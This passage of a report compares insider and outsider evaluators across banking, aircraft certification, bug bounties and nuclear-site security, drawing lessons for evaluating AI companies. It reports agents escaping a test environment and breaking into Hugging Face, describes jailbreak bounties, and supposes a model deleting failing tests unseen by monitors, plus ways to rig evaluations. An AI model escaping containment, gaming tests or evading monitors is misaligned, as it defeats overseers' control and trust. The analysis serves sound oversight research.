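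The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her solely for poor performance. It also defended having several people test a finding before it becomes official. This defense has some merit, because an examiner with a few months at a bank can be wrong, and Goldman did have documents that it regarded as a conflicts policy. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 because the law she relied on didn't cover her complaint, so no court decided who was right about Goldman. The recordings are good evidence of pressure inside the team. They are much weaker evidence that long residence caused it, since a cautious team might have overruled a blunt newcomer anywhere. Still, the fact that a newcomer was the one who objected fits Beim's warning about this kind of deference two years earlier.

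All this happened to people with considerable legal powers. An American bank examiner can look at any of the bank's records and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. The bank can't make an examiner leave, and the examiner's agency can order it to stop a practice, fine it, or remove its managers. An evaluator working under a contract has only the access and protection it gives, which is the main weakness of Anthropic's comparison between its embedded evaluators and resident bank examiners. An outside evaluator may have one advantage, the right to publish. Bank ratings and examination reports are secret, so an examiner whose superiors suppress a finding has no lawful way to make it public.

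### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

Aircraft certification relied most on insiders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role when the company developed the 737 MAX. Boeing paid them and, under a system introduced in 2009, also selected them. Previously, the FAA had appointed such delegates itself.

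Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published the most detailed inquiry, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the delegates knew of the test, but none of them told the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the delegates who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.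 The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, had already reported signs of such pressure in 2019.

The delegates were only part of the failure. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but key FAA engineers never received a revised safety assessment. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decide what training pilots need. A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud. The House committee also described cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers, so working for the government did not guarantee independence.

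The FAA's main argument for delegation is staffing. Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all of the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA would also have to find qualified people, and those who understand a new flight-control system best are the ones who designed it. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and should continue. Its supporters could point out that major US airlines went nine years, from 2009 to 2018, without a passenger death in an accident. That record is impressive, but it reflects the work of pilots, maintenance crews and air traffic controllers as well as certifiers, and MCAS passed certification under the same system during those years.

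Congress kept delegation but tried to protect the delegates. Under a law passed in December 2020, the FAA approves each delegate and assigns its own specialists to advise them. The law forbids managers from interfering with the delegates' work and requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA must also review new and critical design features itself before it delegates any of the checking. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the delegates' reporting lines, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them. The panel also reported that some employees were still afraid to raise concerns.

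The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each finished 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing's delegates resume issuing these certificates, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. Issuing them is a much narrower task than approving a design, but the alternation resembles that of the bank examinations and would let someone check whether insiders and outsiders find different numbers of defects in the same product.

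### What carries over to AI

Like Boeing and the large banks, AI companies know far more than the people who check them, and there are too few qualified outsiders to do all the checking. The records from these industries suggest that access does not protect evaluators from pressure, since Boeing's delegates and the New York Fed's examiners had plenty of access and were still pressured. In both places, people had an unwelcome finding, but it stalled as it was passed up the hierarchy. Designers of AI evaluations should therefore ask who can stop a finding from reaching the person who has to act on it.

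These industries also have detailed standards that AI evaluation mostly lacks. An auditor compares a client's accounts with accounting rules, and an aircraft engineer has regulations that specify how unlikely a catastrophic failure must be. An AI evaluator often has to judge whether a risk is acceptable without an agreed threshold, or with one that the company wrote. The forensic experts hired by opposing sides were more biased when they used the more subjective of their two tools, so familiarity probably does more harm in AI evaluation than it seems to do in accounting.

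Liability is also weaker for AI evaluators. Investors can sue an auditor who misses a fraud, and Andersen's clients left it after the Enron scandal. These risks may partly explain why long service does so little visible harm to audits. No AI evaluator has faced anything similar, and it isn't clear what a court would hold one responsible for. Bankruptcies, bank failures and crashes also eventually showed which auditors, examiners and certifiers had been wrong. If a model passes an evaluation and causes no disaster, it might have been safe, or it might never have met the conditions in which it would fail.

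An auditor who learns a manufacturer's accounts can use most of that knowledge for a decade, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. Knowledge of an AI company's infrastructure, its habits and the weak points in its monitoring should last longer than knowledge of any one model. Still, an embedded AI evaluator's knowledge probably goes out of date faster than an auditor's, and there is no reason to think that their friendships with company staff fade faster too. That would be a reason for shorter stays than the ten years Europe allows its auditors, though by December 2026 no embedded evaluator had spent a full year inside a frontier AI company.

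## Bug bounties: what outsiders without inside knowledge find

Boeing's delegates and the New York Fed's examiners knew a great deal but struggled to get their findings past other people. Most bug bounty hunters, by contrast, know only what the public knows about a system, but they earn nothing until they report a flaw.

A company that runs a bounty publishes which products people may test and what it will pay for different kinds of flaw. Bounty hunters search at their own expense. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Google, where company engineers decide whether a report is valid, how serious the flaw is and what to pay. Most reports lead to no confirmed flaw. In 2023 Google paid 632 people from 68 countries.

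In DeAngelo's terms, a bounty raises the chance of reporting a discovered flaw close to one, as long as no criminal or broker offers more for it. But hunters report to the company, which decides whether the finding counts, and the public may never hear of it.

### What hunters have found in software

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examines three years of bounties for two web browsers. The daily costs come from SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, and the average bounty is calculated from the totals.

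| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Total cost | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Average bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Cost per day | $485 | $658 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

Finifter and colleagues estimated that one developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day, so each bounty program cost roughly as much as one employee. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in Chrome's stable releases, the versions most people use. Google's most prolific internal researcher found 263 flaws.

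Bounties are less of a bargain than these totals suggest, because the totals cover only the rewards. Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also had to pay staff to check the reports, including the worthless ones. Hunters also did a lot of unpaid work. The security firm Trail of Bits calculated in *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) that the top seven hunters in a set of Facebook data averaged $34,255 a year, and that the top six on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, averaged $16,544. Trail of Bits sells security reviews, so it has a reason to make bounties look bad, but Finifter and colleagues also found that hunting typically pays less than a full-time job.

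Outsiders also find different flaws than staff do. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders sent 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. Their reports differed significantly from internal ones in the type of error, the part of the browser affected and the severity. About 79% of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of internal reports.

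Attackers care about stable releases too. Atefi and colleagues could identify 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that had been exploited. All of the Chromium flaws and 89% of the Firefox flaws affected stable releases. In both browsers, outsiders' targets resembled attackers' targets more than the staff's did, although 55 exploited flaws is a small sample.

A second hunter independently reported only 4% to 12% of the flaws, depending on the browser and the type of release. This suggests that evaluators' findings overlap much less than in the theory's pessimistic case, where an outsider finds only what the insider already knows. The true overlap is probably higher, because a company often fixes a flaw before anyone else has time to find it.

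The browser record is seriously limited as evidence about outsiders because Chromium and Firefox publish their source code. These bounty hunters lacked inside knowledge of the companies but could read as much of the code as they wanted, whereas a hunter who attacks a commercial AI model usually gets only a chat window.

### Why newcomers keep finding things

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied payouts from 35 public programmes on HackerOne. They found that the probability of a hunter making a kth find in the same programme falls as k^−1.85, while the hunter's total reward grows as k^1.40. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore falls as k^−0.45, and for a tenth find it is about 35% of what it was for the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff grows slowly, as k^0.19, so hunters do better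 by moving between programmes.

Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory that each person brings particular skills and habits to a program, finds the bugs those can uncover, and then stops finding new ones. They advise companies to put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping the successful ones. In their data, a program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds.

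This is the reverse of Italian audits, where new auditors seemed to need about three years to become fully useful. The difference may be in the tasks, since a hunter can try a favourite technique on any website, while an auditor has to learn how one client keeps its books.

The HackerOne figures don't record hours, though, so a hunter who stopped finding flaws may have stopped looking rather than run out of ideas. They also come from payouts, which leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. Doubling the number of people who search might therefore add much less than the 2.1 suggests.

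Google's experience suggests that the skill of bug hunters matters more than their number. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after. Hunters went from finding one flaw every three months in the most sensitive products to finding ten. The total number of flaws found rose much less, by roughly 20% for each doubling of the average payout. Veteran hunters turned to more valuable targets. The number of newcomers barely changed, but a few of them were unusually productive.

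Google didn't assign the higher rewards at random, and it launched a separate bounty for its cloud products three months later, which may account for some of the increase. Two Google programmes that kept their posted rewards the same had no significant change.

### The flood of machine-written reports

AI has made bug reports easier to write, especially bad ones. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bounty on 1 February 2026 because of junk reports. By April the junk had nearly stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on the blog of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI. About 15% to 16% identified real vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI. The post predicted close to 50 published vulnerabilities for the year, and the project later counted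 81. Better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement, but closing the bounty may have helped by removing a reason to send junk.

Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty on 1 October 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google blamed a rise in automated submissions and said the "vast majority" were invalid.

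At curl's rate, reviewers read six or seven reports for each real vulnerability. If only 2% of reports were valid, they would read 50 for each one. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic model of bounties, finds that more participants can make a bounty less attractive to the company running it.

One response is to restrict who can take part. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Inviting only hunters with a good record saves a company's reviewers time but may shut out the newcomers whom Maillart and colleagues consider valuable.

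AI may also make the crowd less varied. The curl post mentions very detailed duplicate reports that people writing by hand would not have produced. If a thousand hunters all use the same two or three models, they may search in much the same places, which would weaken the main argument for having so many.

### Bounties for breaking AI safeguards

Most well-known AI bounties pay for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on a whole set of forbidden questions.

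Anthropic described two such tests in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 post about filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. In a private bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and opened the new version to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

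OpenAI has run bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology since July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one jailbreak that cleared all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team that cleared them with several jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions and a $25,000 prize, and covered only one product. In July 2026 OpenAI made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

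These are calls for applicants, so they give prizes and rules but no results. The public can't use them to judge OpenAI's safeguards without knowing how many people tried, for how long and with what success. The higher prize doesn't show how well the safeguards work either. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had won, because too few skilled people had applied, or because a jailbreak of the newer model would do more harm.

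### What it means when nobody wins

Suppose every hour of effort has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. If that chance were one in 1,000, a bounty with 3,000 hours of effort would end without a winner about 5% of the time. Anthropic's private bounty had no winner, which is fairly good evidence that the chance was lower than one in 1,000.

The lack of a winner in the prototype's 3,000-hour bounty isn't good evidence that the prototype was stronger than the version someone later broke. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour bounty would have no winner about 44% of the time. Ten people working full-time for ten weeks would put in 4,000 hours and have about a two-in-three chance of finding a universal jailbreak. One success is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but a company that announced "3,000 hours and no winner"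 could easily have a safeguard that a small, determined group would break within a few months.

The private bounty's participants averaged about 16 hours each, but an expert's sixteenth hour is probably more useful than a beginner's. The best people may not have entered. If 100 equally able hunters compete for a single $25,000 prize, and there is a 50% chance that one of them will win it, each can expect $125 on average, which is poor pay for two days' work. Someone who could sell a jailbreak, or wanted to use it, would also have a reason not to enter and to keep it secret.

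A bounty's results also depend on how it defines winning. Anthropic's public challenge had four winners, but it would have had only one if it had counted only universal jailbreaks. A criminal with one dangerous question doesn't need a universal jailbreak, so a report of a bounty should include partial successes, along with the number of participants, their hours and their skill.

### Rules of engagement

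Bounty hunters work under rules the company writes. Many programmes offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules in good faith. Without one, a researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model doesn't know whether the company will thank them, close their account or take legal action.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI lags well behind software security in handling flaws reported by outsiders. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, and disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal safe harbours. The broad scope is important because a bounty for biological jailbreaks doesn't protect or reward someone who discovers that a model gives dangerous medical advice. The paper also proposes a shared system for sending reports to every company affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model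 often works on another's.

Non-disclosure terms are harder to judge. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounties covered all prompts, answers and findings with a non-disclosure agreement. Publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would help people who want to misuse it, but the agreement also stops hunters from telling the public that the safeguard failed, which would reveal no method. A company could keep the method secret and still let hunters publish that they succeeded and when. The curl project has gone further for less dangerous flaws, asking people since 26 October 2026 to report any of low or medium severity in public.

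### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours (Chowdhary 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty. Former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team founded the company, which sells AI security tools.

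Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site, summarised a *Washington Post* account based on a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents exploited flaws in software that Anthropic bought from other firms to reach meeting notes, salary details and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral described this as a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary office software could expose even the most advanced of them.

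Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that Cathedral had reached only some business contacts and basic account records, not customer conversations, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

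Neither company is neutral, since Cathedral sells protection against the danger it described and Anthropic was judging whether someone who had embarrassed it had followed Anthropic's rules. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s request. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view supports Cathedral's finding, but a draft report can't establish what the agents did inside Anthropic's systems. A neutral body with both companies' logs might have been able to establish that.

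Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the suppliers' products. If so, the outsiders succeeded where responsibility was split between companies, after failing against the software that Anthropic's engineers had presumably checked most closely. This was a test of office security, so it is weak evidence of how well outsiders can evaluate a model. But AI companies also run their models on systems from many suppliers, and people who don't know how a company divides up its work may be more likely to test the gaps.

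### When numbers can replace inside knowledge

If 100 strangers each have a 1% chance of finding a flaw, and their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will find it. With 300 strangers, the chance is 95%. This approach suits the search for universal jailbreaks well because anyone with access to the product can look for one, a single person can find one alone, and the company can check a reported jailbreak by running it.

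Recruiting more outsiders doesn't help when each has no chance of finding the problem. That was the case for the fault METR found in Anthropic's monitoring, and it would be the case for any misbehaviour that occurs only inside the company. For a backdoor with an obscure trigger, each person's chance of finding it may be so small that no realistic number of people would be enough.

Bounties also work badly for flaws that are hard to prove. A hunter can demonstrate a jailbreak in a minute, but it would take hundreds of careful trials to show that a model is slightly more willing to deceive people than it was last month. The company could still dismiss the result as noise and pay nothing. And nobody can win a bounty for reporting that the remaining risk is too high, because that is a judgement about all the evidence.

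AI companies could make some of these flaws easier to find by giving hunters more information about their systems. Browser makers already do this by publishing their code. An AI company could give a vetted group its safeguard designs, or a copy of the model with its internal settings, and keep paying by results. The group would be smaller than a public crowd, and a dishonest member would have more to steal.

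## Insider-threat research: colleagues' blind spots and the risk of giving access

Insider-threat research studies people who abuse their trusted access to organisations such as banks, armies and nuclear sites, through theft, leaks, sabotage or violence. It has found that organisations misjudge their own staff, which is a reason not to leave evaluation entirely to colleagues. But an outsider who gets an employee's access also becomes an insider, so the same research is a reason for AI companies to be careful about whom they let in.

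### Why organisations misjudge their own people

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from many industries as lessons for people who protect nuclear material. In every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, an insider either committed the theft or helped.

Casinos and diamond mines assume that their employees may steal. Intelligence agencies and many nuclear organisations see their staff as a carefully screened elite and praise loyalty because it helps morale. Their managers can come to believe that insider threats are a problem for other organisations, a belief Bunn and Sagan call NIMO ("not in my organization"). AI companies that hire selectively and talk a lot about their mission are probably prone to it too.

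In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an operation against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After death threats, her security service put extra guards at her residence, but it was preparing for an attack from outside. Some officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, because she could hardly claim to be secular if she sent people from one community out of her house. On 31 October two Sikh guards, one of them her personal favourite, assassinated her.

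Bunn and Sagan use the case to warn managers about the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a well-liked person is also trustworthy. However, the officials' plan would presumably have moved loyal guards too, only because of their religion. The case supports checking everyone more than it supports guessing who is dangerous.

Colleagues can also ignore a danger they have noticed. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of fellow officers and supervisors, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, and the Army was short of people with his training. The detailed files that might have revealed a pattern stayed at each post, and the Army destroyed them when an officer moved on.

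An internal evaluator who doubts a colleague's safety test has similar incentives, since objecting means weeks of argument and there is no penalty for staying quiet. But Hasan intended harm, while most bad evaluations are probably honest mistakes. Bunn and Sagan also chose their cases because they went wrong, so the cases can't show how many organisations were right to trust their staff.

### How advance knowledge spoiled tests at Y-12

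So far, inside knowledge has mostly helped evaluators find faults. It can also ruin a test if the people being tested know what the evaluator will do.

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards practise against mock attackers. A live exercise cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and staged only some of them. On 26 June 2003 the guards won all four live exercises. The simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, so the site manager became suspicious.

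The site belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE), whose Office of Inspector General confirmed the suspicion in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Two participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before the exercise. Both denied that this affected what they did, but the inspectors called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

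The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. Much of it has a plausible equivalent in AI evaluation:

| What guards described at Y-12 | What could happen in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would target | Staff see the test questions and train the model or its filters on them |
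| A guard followed the mock attackers as they toured the site | Staff read the evaluator's queries in the company's logs |
| Managers swapped in better-prepared guards | The company submits a model with stronger safeguards than customers get |
| Six or seven extra armed guards waited on stand-by | The company adds human monitors for the week of the test |
| Guards put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered hits | Someone tampers with the scoring code |

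The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, denied leaking anything. They said Wackenhut trained guards at the site's most vulnerable points, which were also the obvious targets for an exercise, so a guard could easily mistake normal preparation for a leak. Their explanation might account for some of the testimony, but not the part about Vaseline.

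Wackenhut also helped plan the exercises its own guards took part in, and part of its fee depended on its performance. The inspectors recommended "firewalls" to keep test information away from the guards.

Test material leaked again nine years later. After a security breach at Y-12 in July 2012, the Department of Energy sent inspectors to examine the whole security organisation (Friedman, 2012, *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*). The inspection included a test of the guards' knowledge. On 29 August, the day before the test was scheduled, a copy turned up in one of the guards' patrol vehicles, according to *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating, but questions testimony* (Huotari, 2012).

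*DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that the government sent the test in an encrypted email to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. The test then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid". They told investigators that they hadn't noticed its heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". The inspector general doubted this but couldn't prove that anyone had meant to cheat. Encryption didn't prevent the leak because the email's intended recipients passed the test on. The email hadn't specifically told them to keep it secret.

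Even a partial leak can badly distort a result. Suppose a safeguard fails against 10% of attacks, and an evaluator plans to try 100. If the company's staff see 60 of them in advance and block those, the evaluator will record about 4 failures instead of 10, even though the safeguard is no better against attacks the staff haven't seen.

The evaluator can detect a leak by keeping some attacks secret. If attacks normally succeed 10% of the time, the chance that all 60 leaked attacks would fail by luck is about 0.2%. If they do all fail while the 40 secret attacks succeed at the usual rate, the evaluator has good reason to suspect a leak. Writing down predictions before a test also helps, because the Y-12 manager might never have asked questions if a simulation hadn't predicted two defeats.

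Embedded evaluators need these precautions more than remote ones do. They learn a lot by sitting near the company's engineers, but this also gives the engineers a chance to learn about the tests.

### Evaluators as a security risk

Good figures on how often insiders do harm are scarce. Many recent ones come from companies that sell protection against insiders and benefit when the problem looks large. Bunn and Sagan cite a 1990 database from the RAND Corporation, a research institute without that motive. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts it recorded at guarded non-nuclear sites. This is a reason to doubt that hiring more guards would solve the problem, but the figure may partly reflect how many of the people at those sites were guards.

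Such databases have a reporting bias, because they include only the incidents that someone noticed and was willing to disclose. A copied file is harder to notice than missing cash, because the original is still there. Suppose outsiders and insiders each steal from a group of companies 100 times, and the companies notice 90 of the outsiders' thefts and 30 of the insiders'. Insiders would then account for a quarter of the known thefts but half of the real ones. Employers may also dismiss a thief quietly to avoid embarrassment, which lowers the insiders' share further. Collections of famous cases can instead overrepresent insiders, because people retell dramatic betrayals for decades.

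An AI company considering admitting six evaluators would want to know how often people with access abuse it. Neither a list of thefts nor the 41% figure can show this, because both leave out the people who had access and did nothing wrong.

As of February 2026, METR's published rules for protecting the companies it evaluates divide information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an evaluation know which unreleased model they are testing and what it can do. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even with people who know which model it is. Only they can query the model or read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code.

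METR checks the backgrounds and references of new staff, then gives them live practice in handling awkward questions. It warns them about less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, or bets on public prediction markets about topics they may have inside knowledge of. Even telling someone that METR doesn't have access to a model reveals information, because people can draw conclusions when METR declines to say the same about another model. METR also monitors logins and data access, reviews who has access to what, and records slips and near misses so that staff can learn from them.

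These rules are sensible, but their existence doesn't show how well they work. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor examined the design of its controls at one point in time, but not how they performed over a longer period. The rules also make METR's staff less frank in public. Staff aren't allowed to use private information to comment on AI companies, and outside official statements they should avoid sweeping claims, such as saying that no company has a model that can do a certain task. The staff who know most about unreleased models therefore can't correct a false public impression themselves and have to rely on METR's official reports to do it.

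Employees are a security risk too. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives met, according to the criminal complaint as reported in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the engineer had no authority to enter the room, and that security staff later found a second, similar recorder in his bag. He pleaded not guilty, the news site Ifeng reported in November 2026, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

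If 2,000 of a company's employees have sensitive access, adding six evaluators increases the number of insiders by 0.3%. The risk would rise by a similarly small proportion if evaluators had the same access as employees and were no more likely to leak. But an evaluator may see more than a typical employee. An organisation like METR, which has had access to internal models at four companies, could also leak secrets from all of them or carry them from one company to a rival. METR separates its projects, which addresses this danger.

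### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

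Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes their roles. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and each gave an account of the dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him which messages were the problem. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
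- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.
- Wang said that the stated reason was opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department hadn't done so.

OpenAI disputes their version. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's position that all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI calls the matter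 a "breach of trust", while according to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI hasn't published the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right. It might have legitimate reasons for withholding them, including the employees' privacy. Both sides could also be partly right, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow. Wang's explanation doesn't involve METR.

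OpenAI had dismissed researchers for alleged leaks before. Woo and Palazzolo reported two such dismissals in April 2024, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One researcher belonged to a safety team and the other had spent time on one, and it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked. The apparent pattern of five dismissals is weak evidence that OpenAI singles out safety staff unless we know how many other employees it dismissed for the same reason.

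The three researchers say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff like the one in which 39% of Boeing's delegates reported undue pressure. But the fear they describe would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. An employee who sees METR's main contact lose his job, and doesn't know which rule he broke, may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. Evaluators would then lose much of the unwritten knowledge that makes their formal access useful.

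The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end or limit its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the company named METR as one of four organisations that would assess it from inside.

A company could reduce the fear without revealing its secrets by giving staff who deal with evaluators a written list of what they may share, naming someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases, and keeping a record of the answers. METR gives its own staff guidance on difficult cases, and the company's employees need it just as much.

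### Whether security requires small evaluation teams

An AI company can reasonably argue that evaluation teams should be small because each additional evaluator might leak something. If, for example, each evaluator has a 1% chance of causing a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five evaluators and 18% with 20.

But the damage also depends on how much each person knows. Under need-to-know access, people see only what their own task requires. If the 20 evaluators work in four groups, and each group sees a different quarter of the secrets, the expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × ¼, or 5% of the secrets per year. Five evaluators who each see everything would have the same expected loss, because they would have fewer leaks but each leak would expose more.

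Dividing knowledge makes warning signs easier to miss, as happened with the Army's scattered files on Hasan. One evaluator might know that a model sometimes deletes failing tests, while another knows that the company's monitors ignore such deletions. Neither fact is very alarming alone. Somebody on the team therefore needs to know everything the team knows. Adding one coordinator with full access raises the expected loss from 5% to 6%, which seems acceptable.

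Separation of duties means that no single person can complete a sensitive task alone. For example, if one evaluator asks to take a file out of the building, someone else has to approve it. This works well against a lone thief but less well against collusion or coercion. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that only two managers together could open. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to open the vault, and took £26 million. (Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.) In a case of collusion, two of Indira Gandhi's guards worked together to assassinate her.

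Separation of duties can protect the evaluation as well as the secrets. At Y-12, the same contractor helped plan the exercises and supplied the guards. The redaction terms at Anthropic and OpenAI allow the company to check an evaluator's report for secrets. An AI company with such terms could give that job to security staff who don't stand to gain from a favourable report.

A third option is a supervised room where evaluators can read sensitive material but not take it away. In American patent lawsuits, courts often let the other side's experts inspect source code only on an offline computer in a secure room. Such a room is better suited to reading training records and safeguard designs than to running experiments, which can require weeks of work with a model. It doesn't stop evaluators from remembering what they read. If company staff supervise the room, they can also see which files interest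 the evaluator, much as the guard at Y-12 allegedly followed the mock attackers. A supervisor who reports to neither side's evaluation team would reduce that problem.

The case for small teams is strongest for access to a model's weights, because a single theft could give someone a complete copy. Dividing the weights among evaluators doesn't help much if the work requires the whole model. A company can reasonably let very few people handle the weights, or keep them on its own machines and let evaluators run experiments there without downloading anything. But people who review a risk report or test the public product don't need the weights, so restricting access to them doesn't justify limiting the size of the whole team.

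## Company teams and outside reviewers judging the same AI models

On several occasions between April 2025 and August 2026, company staff and outsiders judged the same AI model, or the same evidence about one. Nobody designed these cases as experiments, and the two sides seldom had equal access, time or skill. But launches and reputations depended on some of them, and the published accounts show where a judgement went wrong or was ignored.

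### Testers who thought something was off

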